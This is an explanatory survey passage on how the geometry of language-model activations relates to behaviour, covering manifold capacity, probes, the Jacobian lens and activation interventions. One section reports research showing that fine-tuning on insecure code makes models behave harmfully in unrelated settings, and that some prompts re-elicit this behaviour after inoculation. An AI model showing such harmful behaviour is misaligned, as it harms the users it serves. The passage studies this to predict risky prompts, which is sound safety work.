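A higher dimension reduces few-shot error, although it also lowers manifold capacity. The few-shot formula holds the total variance fixed, so a class with more dimensions scatters less along each of them, and errors in the two class averages have less effect on a new input. Manifold capacity requires every point to be on the correct side of the boundary, so each extra direction in which a class extends adds a constraint. Whether high-dimensional classes are easier or harder to tell apart therefore depends on the task.

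Sorscher and colleagues report that the formula accurately predicted few-shot performance in all their simulations, which used recordings from macaque visual cortex and activations from image networks. The formula's terms differ in importance between systems. In brain scans of people viewing images, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that differences in accuracy between visual areas came from the distance between centres, whereas in most layers of artificial networks they came from the dimension. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the same theory to the layers of Llama-3-8B.

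### Which classes compete

A model that predicts the next word has thousands of options, so it is useful to predict which few of them compete. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, studied this in 36 vision, audio and language models. They scaled the centroid of every class to length 1, then classified each activation by its dot product with each centroid. For the language models that predict the next word, the classes were 320 common words from a collection of short stories, and each activation came from the token just before the word.

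The size of a class's cloud was a poor guide to errors. Among 89 classes of images with almost the same radius in the vision model DINOv3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. The direction of the scatter mattered much more. Rotating each cloud at random around its own centroid raised average accuracy from 85.5% to 100% without changing any cloud's centroid or size. A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions leaves almost no scatter in the direction of any particular centroid, so the improvement shows that the original clouds lean towards the centroids of other classes.

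For a single rival class, their theory reduces to a formula similar to the one for two Gaussian clouds. Let u and v be the standard deviations of the scatter along the true and the rival centroid, relative to the length of the true centroid. If g is the cosine between the two centroids and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of scatter, the error is

Φ(−(1 − g) / √(u² + v² − 2ρuv)).

With the average values for the strongest rivals in Qwen3-32B (u and v of about 0.39, g of 0.50 and ρ of 0.45), this gives an error of 11% from one rival alone. The full theory combines 20 rivals.

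Avidan and colleagues chose each class's rivals by how much the class's activations scatter towards the rivals' centroids. This measure of overlap identified competitors better than the distance between centroids did. In DINOv3, the competitors of "leopard" included "snow leopard" and "jaguar", while those of "king crab" included "plate", presumably because the two often appear in the same photograph. For each class, one rival out of 999 was the strongest competitor for more than half of the images, and about 14 rivals accounted for 90% of them.

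Predicted and measured class accuracies correlated at 0.951 in DINOv3 and 0.955 in Qwen3-32B. The predictions were typically off by about 4 percentage points for images and 7 for words. These figures include a correction, because the theory alone predicted too few errors in every model. Real scatter has more extreme values than a Gaussian, so the correction enlarges all radii in a model by one factor, fitted to the measured accuracies. A single factor can't explain why some classes do worse than others, so the high correlations are still informative.

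The theory also explains why larger models can do better without tighter clouds. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, the average radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20, but accuracy rose from 41% to 57% because less of the scatter pointed towards the strongest rivals and their centroids moved further apart in direction. These accuracies are all for the centroid classifier, which performs much like a trained linear classifier but isn't the model's unembedding. The study therefore predicts which words are hard to decode, but doesn't directly predict which words the model will confuse in its answers.

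### Separable classes with a misaligned readout

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, used manifold capacity to separate two causes of a wrong answer in a language model. Either the classes overlap in the activations, or they are separable but the unembedding puts the boundaries in the wrong places. They gave the base Llama-3.1-8B model sentences that expressed joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise, and asked for the category. The prompt contained either an instruction that listed the categories or solved examples.

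To measure capacity, they randomly projected the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded the number of dimensions at which a linear boundary could no longer reliably separate one category from the rest. Capacity is the number of categories divided by that number. For example, if five categories remain separable down to about 20 dimensions, the capacity is about 0.25.

With up to five solved examples, the model was less accurate than with the instruction, but the capacity of its final activations was higher. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of examples. With five examples, it ranged from below 10% to about 60%, yet the worst runs had nearly the same capacity as the best ones in every layer. Guessing among five categories would give 20%, so overlapping classes alone could not explain an accuracy below 10%. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the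 right category scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so in some of these runs the model may have given the highest score to a word that was not a category.

When the examples consistently used the wrong label names, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences, accuracy was low but capacity was about as high as with the correct names. Using letters instead of names lowered capacity, so poor separation may explain some of the errors in that case. Prompts optimised by gradient descent gave higher accuracy than solved examples, despite a lower capacity.

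Kirsanov and colleagues infer the misalignment from the gap between capacity and accuracy, and they suggest measuring it directly by comparing a trained classifier with the model's unembedding. The size of the effect is uncertain until someone does this for the same prompts. But their results show that high separability doesn't guarantee correct answers, and that capacity alone isn't enough to rank prompts.

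### Concepts that interfere with each other

A model may also fail because two concepts it must combine have similar directions. Suppose each concept present adds a vector of length 1 to an activation, and a later layer detects the first concept by taking the activation's dot product with that concept's vector. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the result is 1 when the first concept is present and 0 when only the second is. If their cosine is 0.6, the result is 1.6 when both are present and 0.6 when only the second is, so the later layer can more easily mistake one concept for the other, especially if the activation is noisy.

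*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such interference predicts a model's own mistakes. A question like "In which year was the author of *1984* born?" combines the simpler questions of who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. The researchers used only combinations for which the model answered both simpler questions correctly. For each simpler question, they recorded the last activation and subtracted the average for similar prompts, then measured the cosine between the two results. Without that subtraction, the cosine mostly reflected the type of prompt.

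In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the combined questions fell as the cosine grew, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions with similar interference. The correlation would be weaker for single questions, because averaging over groups removes most of the variation between them. Ranking individual questions by interference still identified failures better than choosing questions at random would, and the method also worked in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

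For facts in other languages, Lu and colleagues compared the activation for an English question with the directions in which activations for the other language vary. Interference predicted failures in every language they tested on Llama-3.2-3B, but not in Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that Qwen's bilingual training may let it store facts directly in Chinese, so it doesn't have to combine an English-like fact with a language.

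Unlike the studies of class separation, this one predicts the model's answers, without running the combined question. The researchers used a 10% validation set to choose the layer, so the method still needs some tested combinations. The evidence from large models is also correlational, so facts with similar activations might be hard to combine for another reason, such as rarely occurring together in the training text. Lu and colleagues ruled out this explanation only in small models that they trained on artificial commands.

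### Long prompts and rounding

For single inputs, the simplest prediction is that a model can't distinguish two prompts whose final activations are identical. The injectivity theorem makes identical activations almost impossible in exact arithmetic, but they can occur when a computer rounds numbers. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) attributes failures at simple copying and counting partly to representational collapse, in which the final activations for different long sequences become too similar to tell apart at limited precision.

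Suppose a prompt has one "0" followed by n copies of "1", and an attention head gives every token equal weight and writes the share of ones, n/(n + 1), into one coordinate. An extra "1" changes this share by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is 0.0076 for n = 10 but only 0.0001 for n = 100. The number format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so values just below 1 are 1/256 apart. The shares for 18 and 19 ones round to the same number, and from about 511 ones, every share rounds to 1. When the shares for two prompts round to the same number, any later computation that depends only on this coordinate will give the same count for both.

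A real model has many heads, unequal attention weights and information about positions, so it could keep the two prompts apart for much longer. It could also miscount even when the activations differ. So although collapse is enough to make a model confuse two prompts, a counting error alone doesn't show that collapse has occurred.

Von Strauss later measured the distances between the activations of ordinary prompts, using up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts, in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models computed in bfloat16, yet no two prompts had identical final activations. In a small GPT-2 that he trained, 99% of prompts were at least about a fifth of the average activation length from their nearest neighbour, and this figure stayed nearly constant during training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activations within 0.01 of each other occurred only in the early layers.

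Across prompts of 16 to 512 tokens, these gaps stayed fairly stable relative to the length of the activation vectors. But among the pairs with the smallest distance per differing token, that distance shrank further in longer prompts. This is a weak form of the effect seen in long repetitive sequences. The texts came from different reviews and websites, so most pairs differed in many tokens. The results are therefore weak evidence about prompts that differ in a single digit or word, where confusion is more likely.

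Von Strauss also examined how much rounding it takes to merge two activations. Activations remain distinct if rounding moves each one by less than half the smallest gap between any two. With d coordinates, this is guaranteed when each coordinate is rounded to the nearest multiple of a step smaller than the gap divided by √d. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 coordinates, the step must be less than 1/64 of the gap to guarantee this. A larger step could merge activations but won't necessarily do so.

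At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in this model, mostly in the deeper layers. One reason may be that the largest coordinate in a layer set the step for all the others. If that coordinate is 100, the step at 4 bits is 13.3, and every value between −6.7 and 6.7 becomes zero. A separate step for each coordinate might have prevented many collisions. Von Strauss rounded copies of the activations after each run, so the rounding did not affect the model's answers. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model that computes with 4-bit activations would confuse these pairs.

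### Listing the inputs within a radius

Even when two inputs produce different activations, later layers may treat them alike if the activations are close. InversionView (Huang et al., 2024) uses this idea to find other inputs whose activations lie within a set radius of a given activation. It trains a second model to propose inputs from an activation, runs each proposal through the original network, and keeps those whose activations fall within the radius.

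The remaining inputs show which differences the activation barely preserves. For example, suppose a network has to count how often a letter appears in a string. If every string within the radius contains that letter four times but in different places, the activation distinguishes the count but barely distinguishes the positions. If the strings within the radius instead have different counts, a later layer that reads only this activation will probably confuse them.

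The result depends on the radius. A large radius groups together inputs that the network treats differently, and a very small one contains only the original input. The right radius would be the smallest difference that the later layers respond to. The second model may also miss some inputs within the radius, so the list is more reliable evidence that an activation omits a difference between inputs than that it preserves one.

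### Images that are close in CLIP's space

Many multimodal models combine a language model with the image encoder of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. In 2024, Tong and colleagues searched for images that such models might confuse. They looked for pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. A typical pair might show the same animal facing in different directions.

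The researchers chose 150 pairs and, for each pair, wrote a question about the visible difference with two possible answers. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for both images. People scored 95.7%, GPT-4V scored 38.7%, and guessing would score 25%. Closeness in CLIP therefore helped find images that were difficult even for GPT-4V, whose encoder is not public.

But two image vectors with a cosine of 0.95 may still hold the information needed to tell the images apart. If both have length 1, they are 0.32 apart, and a suitable readout could use that difference. The cosine also compares only one summary vector per image, whereas multimodal models such as LLaVA pass activations for many patches of the image to the language model. The patch activations may differ more clearly than the summary vectors.

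In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Fu and colleagues compared multimodal models with direct readouts from the same image encoders, on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The readouts did much better than the complete models, which often performed close to chance. The visual information remained accessible inside the models, and rewording the prompts didn't solve the problem. Fu and colleagues concluded that the language model was the main bottleneck because it made poor use of this information and relied on expectations from text.

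Their tasks differ from the questions about close pairs, so the two results are compatible. An encoder can make some differences hard to read, and a language model can fail to use others that are easy to read. So a wrong answer about an image is not by itself evidence that the encoder confused that image with another.

### Prompts that bring back a trained behaviour

Closeness in activations can also help predict when a model will treat two differently worded prompts alike. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting reduces this effect by asking for the harmful behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. The behaviour can still return when a later prompt contains cues from the training context.

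*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* investigates which prompts bring back a behaviour after inoculation prompting. Prompts were more likely to do so if they produced activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt. Similar wording was an incomplete predictor, so a search for risky prompts that relies on shared words could miss some that look harmless.

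Similar activations may not be what causes a model to confuse two prompts. Activations in late layers reflect much of what the model is about to write, so two prompts may have similar late activations simply because they lead to the same harmful answer. Similarity in an early layer, before the activations reflect the answer, would be a more informative warning sign.

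## When the structure is there and the behaviour is not

A model can answer poorly even when its activations separate inputs clearly or arrange them in order of size. To test this, Cacioli measured the distances between models' activations for numbers, durations and lengths, and checked how well the same models compared such quantities. He worked alone, but registered his hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which left less room to select favourable results.

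### Distances between magnitudes

Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and averaged each number's activations over the sentences. He did the same with 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. He then asked which formula best matched the distances between magnitudes a and b:

- **Linear:** |a − b|
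- **Logarithmic:** |ln a − ln b|
- **Power law:** |a^β − b^β|, with β fitted to the data

On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000. The logarithmic prediction fit better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct), three kinds of magnitude and 16 layers in the upper half of each network. Its RSA correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, although Cacioli elsewhere gives 0.68 as the lowest R², which is a different quantity. For numbers in Llama, the correlations in the best layers were 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear prediction. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which he added later, showed the same pattern less strongly.

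RSA used ranks here, so other curves that flatten at large magnitudes would give similar correlations. For durations, the power law fitted better than the logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers. The distances are compressed, and the logarithm is one good description of the compression.

Cacioli's explanation is efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience in which a system devotes more of its range to inputs that occur often. In the simplest version, the position of a number n is proportional to the combined frequency of the numbers up to n. This gives a logarithmic scale if the frequency of n is proportional to 1/n. In six million mentions of whole numbers on web pages, Cacioli found a frequency proportional to n^−0.77, which he considers close enough to 1/n. With that exponent, though, the simplest version predicts a power law with β = 0.23, in which the step from 100 to 1,000 is 2.8 times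 as long as the step from 1 to 10. The fitted β for numbers was about 0.01, which makes the two steps almost equal, so the models compress numbers more than this version predicts. Nobody has tested the explanation by varying the training data.

### Comparing the same magnitudes

Llama and Mistral were similarly accurate on the main comparison task, which used expressions such as "three dozen". Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio of the two quantities, with the Weber fraction of 0.20 reported earlier. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its accuracy better than the ratio did. The two models therefore behaved differently even though the distances between numbers in their activations were similar.

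Llama's accuracy also follows Weber's law less closely than its Weber fraction suggests. If accuracy reaches 75% at a difference of 20%, and d′ grows with the logarithm of the ratio, accuracy should rise from 57% at a ratio of 1.05 to almost 100% at a ratio of 3. Llama's rose only from 75.2% to 89.2%. Part of the difficulty may have been interpreting the expressions, which has little to do with the ratio.

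Both models performed at chance on durations and lengths, although the distances between their activations were also logarithmic. Cacioli treats this as his most informative result, but the items mixed units, so the models may only have failed to convert between them. He skipped the planned single-unit version, arguing that it could not have changed his overall verdict on whether the models follow Weber's law.

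The same check also casts doubt on the geometry. Equal magnitudes in different units had less similar activations than different magnitudes in the same unit. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are progressively longer, so activations that mainly reflected the unit would also produce roughly logarithmic distances. The models may therefore have had no common scale for durations. If so, their failure to compare durations is not an example of structure without behaviour.

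Numbers written as digits should be a cleaner test, because the distances also came from digits. Cacioli gives two conflicting accounts of Mistral's performance here and doesn't explain the discrepancy. In one, position bias kept Mistral at 50.0%. In the other, both models scored near the maximum on comparisons of this kind, at 97.6% and 99.4%. Even the lower score would not show that Mistral couldn't tell which number was larger, because position bias can hide that distinction.

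### The layer with the clearest structure

To test whether the models use the structure, Cacioli trained a regression to predict the logarithm of a number from its activation. He then shifted activations along the resulting direction during 200 comparisons and recorded the average change in the answer probability, ignoring its sign. As a control, he also shifted them along ten random directions.

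| | Llama, layer 5 | Llama, layer 23 | Mistral, layer 13 | Mistral, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with logarithmic distances | Modest | Strongest | Modest | Strongest |
| Average change in probability | 0.028 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Multiple of the effect of random directions | 4.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

In Llama, the direction had an effect at layer 5 but very little at layer 23, where the distances matched the logarithm best. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most orderly geometry need not be the one that most affects behaviour. The paper gives two values for the effect at layer 23, but only 0.011 is consistent with the effect of 0.009 it reports for random directions. With either value, the largest effect in the table is under three percentage points. In Mistral, the effect was also larger in the earlier layer, but the effect relative to random directions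 was similar in both layers.

The direction itself is uncertain. A linear regression has one weight for each of the 4,096 coordinates, so it can fit 26 points perfectly whatever their assigned values, and it did so in every layer. Cacioli confirmed that the main direction of variation among the numbers followed their logarithm, but many other directions would have fitted the 26 points equally well. He also fitted the direction to digits and applied it to expressions such as "three dozen", which may have different activations in late layers.

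Timing could also explain the weak effect in late layers. In Huang and Chang's counting experiment, image patches still carried the count in the final layers, but changing them no longer affected the answer. Similarly, attention may have copied the information from the number tokens before layer 23. The number tokens would then keep their orderly structure in late layers, after the model had already used it to compare the numbers.

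Cacioli describes the geometry as necessary but not sufficient for comparing magnitudes. He did not test whether it is necessary, because every model he examined had compressed distances. The invertible-map argument also counts, in principle, against the claim that it is necessary.

The evidence supports narrower conclusions than the paper draws, though they are still useful. Distances between the tested numbers were compressed in three model families, yet the models compared numbers in different ways. The base version of Llama had equally orderly distances (an RSA correlation of 0.95, against 0.94 after instruction tuning) but scored 50% because it could not follow the instruction. Logarithmic distances alone therefore do not predict how well a model will do on a comparison task. The results for durations, lengths and late layers need new experiments.

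### Logarithms, straight lines and circles

Other researchers have described the geometry of numbers in ways that seem to contradict this, and Cacioli summarises the dispute. AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found logarithmic spacing along the main directions of variation, but Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes recover a number's value better than its logarithm. Levy and Geva (2025) argued that models represent each digit separately, on a circle with ten positions, so that 9 is next to 0. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found that the distance between two numbers also reflects how many characters they share.

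Cacioli reconciles these findings by noting that a smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over short stretches. The logarithm rises by 0.095 from 100 to 110 and by 0.087 from 110 to 120, so a linear probe does well in this range. Over the numbers from 1 to 1,000, however, the best linear prediction of n from ln n has an R² of only 0.76, so a linear probe would not recover values accurately over the whole range from a logarithmic curve alone.

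A better explanation is that distances and probes respond to different parts of an activation. Suppose that the activation for n has four coordinates:

(ln n, n/10,000, 0.1 cos(2πn/10), 0.1 sin(2πn/10)).

These activations can be correctly described as logarithmic, linear or circular. The distance between 10 and 1,000 is 4.606, and the first coordinate alone gives 4.605. Across all numbers, the distances are almost perfectly logarithmic. But a linear probe can recover n exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by 10,000, even though this coordinate never exceeds 0.1. The last two coordinates place the final digit on a circle, where another probe can read it.

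The circle also changes which numbers are close neighbours. The distance from 500 to 510 is only 0.020, while the distance from 500 to 501 is 0.062, almost all of it from the final digit. An analysis of nearest neighbours would therefore show digit structure, while RSA over a wide range of numbers would show magnitude.

Cacioli could hardly have detected such a circle. Of his 17 numbers from 10 upwards, only the number 15 does not end in zero. He planned to search for periodic structure only if the three formulas fitted very poorly, so he never ran the search. The logarithm explained 55 to 63% of the variance in distances and the number of digits only 8 to 15%, but the number of digits does not show which digits they are. His results therefore show that magnitude dominates the distances between mostly round numbers, but they are not evidence against digit-wise circles. None of the three descriptions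 establishes which part of the activation a model uses for a given task.

### What a successful probe establishes

In the example above, every probe succeeds whether or not a later layer reads the coordinates that the probe uses. A successful probe therefore shows only that a difference can be decoded.

A probe can also succeed without finding much in the activations. The result on manifold capacity implies that a linear boundary in 4,096 coordinates can usually separate about 8,000 prompts into two groups, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore meaningless in most studies, and researchers have to test the probe on new prompts. Even then, if the same words appear in the training and test sentences, the probe can memorise that "run" is a verb and "table" is a noun.

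Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can solve this task only by memorising the words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, and much of its accuracy could come from memorisation. In the language model ELMo, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second.

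High selectivity still says nothing about use, which requires changing the activation. The simplest such control removes the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h) w / ‖w‖².

If the model's answers stay the same, that direction was not needed, but the model may have used another direction that carries the same information. Researchers can check by training a new probe on h′. If it succeeds, they remove its direction too and repeat, as in amnesic probing. The process is complete when no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, which Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed happens if and only if all classes have the same average activation.

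Later layers are not linear, however, and may still separate the classes. For example, if one class has a coordinate of −1 or 1 and the other has a coordinate of 0, both averages can be zero, but an MLP that squares the coordinate can tell them apart. Conversely, a change in the answers could come from a related property that lay along the same direction. Removing random directions shows how much general damage to expect, but it doesn't rule out a related property as the cause.

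### Facts that a model recognises but does not state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) compared the factual knowledge in a model's activations with the knowledge in its outputs. They collected correct and incorrect answers to each question and defined knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, so if a scoring method orders four of them correctly, the measured knowledge is 4/6, or 0.67.

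The external scores came from the model's output probabilities, for example the probability of writing an answer or of judging it true. The internal scores came from a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations. In three open models, the internal scores were consistently higher, with an average relative gap of 40%, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of about 0.70. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

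Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, which explains part of the contrast with free generation. The comparison with the model's own true-or-false judgments is fairer, because they also start from a proposed answer. The probe still had the advantage of training on labelled examples, so it may have learned what correct answers to such questions tend to look like, as well as detecting information already in the model. The gap is still strong evidence that output probabilities understate the information in the activations, much as multimodal models made poor use of visual information that direct readouts could recover. It does not show that the model accessed this information and then answered differently.

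### Unanswerable questions

A small experiment posted by a researcher on an online forum found a similar gap in whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines to answer. About 1,030 of the 3,369 questions had no knowable answer, for example because they were subjective or about the future. A linear probe on the last token of the question separated the two kinds at layer 15 with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each kind) of 97.4%. But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions it did answer lay, if anything, slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it declined.

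The model also declined 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4%, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a question had an answer. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, since the model may not have learned the answer. Many replies to unanswerable questions may also have been reasonable, for example if the model described several views on a matter of opinion.

The probe's task may have been easier than it seems, because the answerable questions came from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones were collected separately, so wording or topic could reveal the source. A second probe, for correct refusals, reached only 74.1%, which the experimenter reads as a sign that the model encodes its decision weakly. But if this probe covered all the questions, labelling every unanswerable question as a correct refusal would have scored 87.5%. The low score could therefore reflect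 the probe's difficulty with a rare class, as there were only 252 correct refusals.

A smaller language model judged which replies counted as refusals, and the experimenter checked only 15 of its judgments by hand and ran no intervention. The experiment is a plausible example of a decodable difference that doesn't appear in the answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment provides no evidence that the model recognises a question as unanswerable and answers anyway.

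### Representations a model can put into words

Such gaps may occur because only some of the information in an activation is in a form that the model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for this form in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They developed a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

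The method measures how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ and position t affects the final activations at that position and all later ones. It then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Each row of UJ, where U is the unembedding matrix, is the direction for one token. The pullback metric also uses a Jacobian, but for the next prediction at one activation. J is averaged over many contexts, so it shows what an activation generally disposes the model to say, even if the model says something else this time. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

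There are more tokens than coordinates in an activation, so a sum of enough token directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a few directions at a time, usually at most 25, with positive weights. They call the set of activations these sums can form the J-space. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

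They split the vectors for whole concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then used each part to swap one concept for another. In one test, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's top five answers. In the other test, the model had to infer an unstated intermediate fact, such as the spider, and a swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to match the new fact.

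| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Inferring a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance. Removing that part would shorten the vector by about 3%, so distances between concepts would hardly change, but most of the effect on the answer would disappear. This is another reason distances can be a poor guide to what a model will say.

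Some tasks didn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it processed the question. The model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed when one sentence was in French. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires estimating the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Changing the numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties in the lens changed the answer to 65.

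A model can therefore use a difference in one task while that difference is unavailable for a verbal report until the question calls for it. Both tests support this, but they are small, with 8 and 11 passages. The language swap affected only the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing directly on the unchanged passage. In the line-break test, the lens contained no numbers, so a swap had almost nothing to change. The evidence there is that the model placed the breaks correctly even though no numbers appeared in the lens.

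### Objections to the workspace account

The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so changing them alters the model's output partly because of how they were chosen, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The results on unstated facts and on tasks the swap does not affect are more informative, because they do not follow from the lens's definition.

The paper also compares the J-space to a global workspace, an idea from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain. Anthropic published invited replies from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are unusually accessible. They doubt that the evidence yet shows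 a unified system, because accessible representations could affect the rest of the network through separate mechanisms and have little in common except their link to future words.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, asked for evidence that information enters the space abruptly, as it seems to in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then tested this by blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% of the network's depth, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached a threshold, then switched to the other, much like the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found.

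Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing. His team repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model. They reproduced the results on multilingual text and found a weak effect on verbal reports, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. On questions that depend on an unstated fact, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the fact. This could mean that related concepts, such as "France" and "Paris", share a direction, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the fact took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against that explanation for that model. Nanda thinks the failures may be due to experimental errors or the weaker model, so it is unclear how far the results extend beyond Claude.

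The lens also misses concepts that have no single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or their representations may not line up with the directions for number tokens. If a concept does not appear in the lens, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, or even that the model could not report it.

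## Testing the link by changing activations

Activations and answers can correlate simply because both depend on the prompt. To find out whether a model uses an arrangement in its activations, such as the order of the weekdays, researchers therefore change the activation and leave the prompt alone. Such an intervention usually has four steps:

1. Run the model on a base prompt and record its answer probabilities.
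2. Choose a target activation h*, such as one from another prompt or an average over many prompts.
3. Run the base prompt again, replace the activation h at one layer and position with the target, and let the remaining layers continue.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the original ones, and with the result of a control change, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

Researchers often replace only part of the activation. If P is the matrix that projects onto a chosen subspace, the new activation is

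h′ = h + P(h* − h).

The edited activation has the target's position within the subspace and keeps everything else from the base prompt. To steer gradually from one activation to another, a researcher repeats the edit with a series of targets between them. These targets usually follow a straight line, but if the natural activations lie on a curve, the line leaves that curve.

### The weekday circle

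The best-known curve of this kind is the circle of weekdays. In 2024, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, with Sunday next to Monday and December next to January. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also replaced the original activation with a position on the circle while the model did calendar arithmetic. They interpret the effects on the answers as evidence that the models use the circle for this task.

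We can measure the distance between two activations on such a shape in a straight line or along the curve or surface they lie on. The second is called the on-manifold distance. On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday in a straight line. Along the circle, the distances are 0.90 and 2.69, so Thursday is exactly three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is.

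Straight-line distance and distance along the curve can even rank pairs of points differently if the curve bends in more dimensions. On the curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), two points a quarter of a turn apart are separated by 2.45 in a straight line and 3.51 along the curve. Two points half a turn apart are closer in a straight line, at 2.00, but farther along the curve, at 7.02.

### Counting characters before a line break

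A curve with this property exists in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to estimate the length of the current line, compare it with the length of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. By the third line, it usually predicted the breaks correctly.

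The researchers averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variance. As two counts get further apart, the similarity between their averages falls, becomes negative, and then rises again. A linear regression still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear probe doesn't show that the activations lie on a straight line.

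Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. If the counts lay on a straight line, either the activations for high counts would be very long or the gaps between neighbouring counts would be very small. If every count had its own perpendicular direction, the counts would take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the activations much longer. The estimate is still imprecise, since classifiers trained to identify the count were typically off by about five characters.

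Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, the researchers removed the subspace that contains it. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but hardly changed otherwise. In the second, they used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and no room for the next word, "aluminum". They replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

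h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three adjacent early layers at the last token, and made a matching change at the token before it. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

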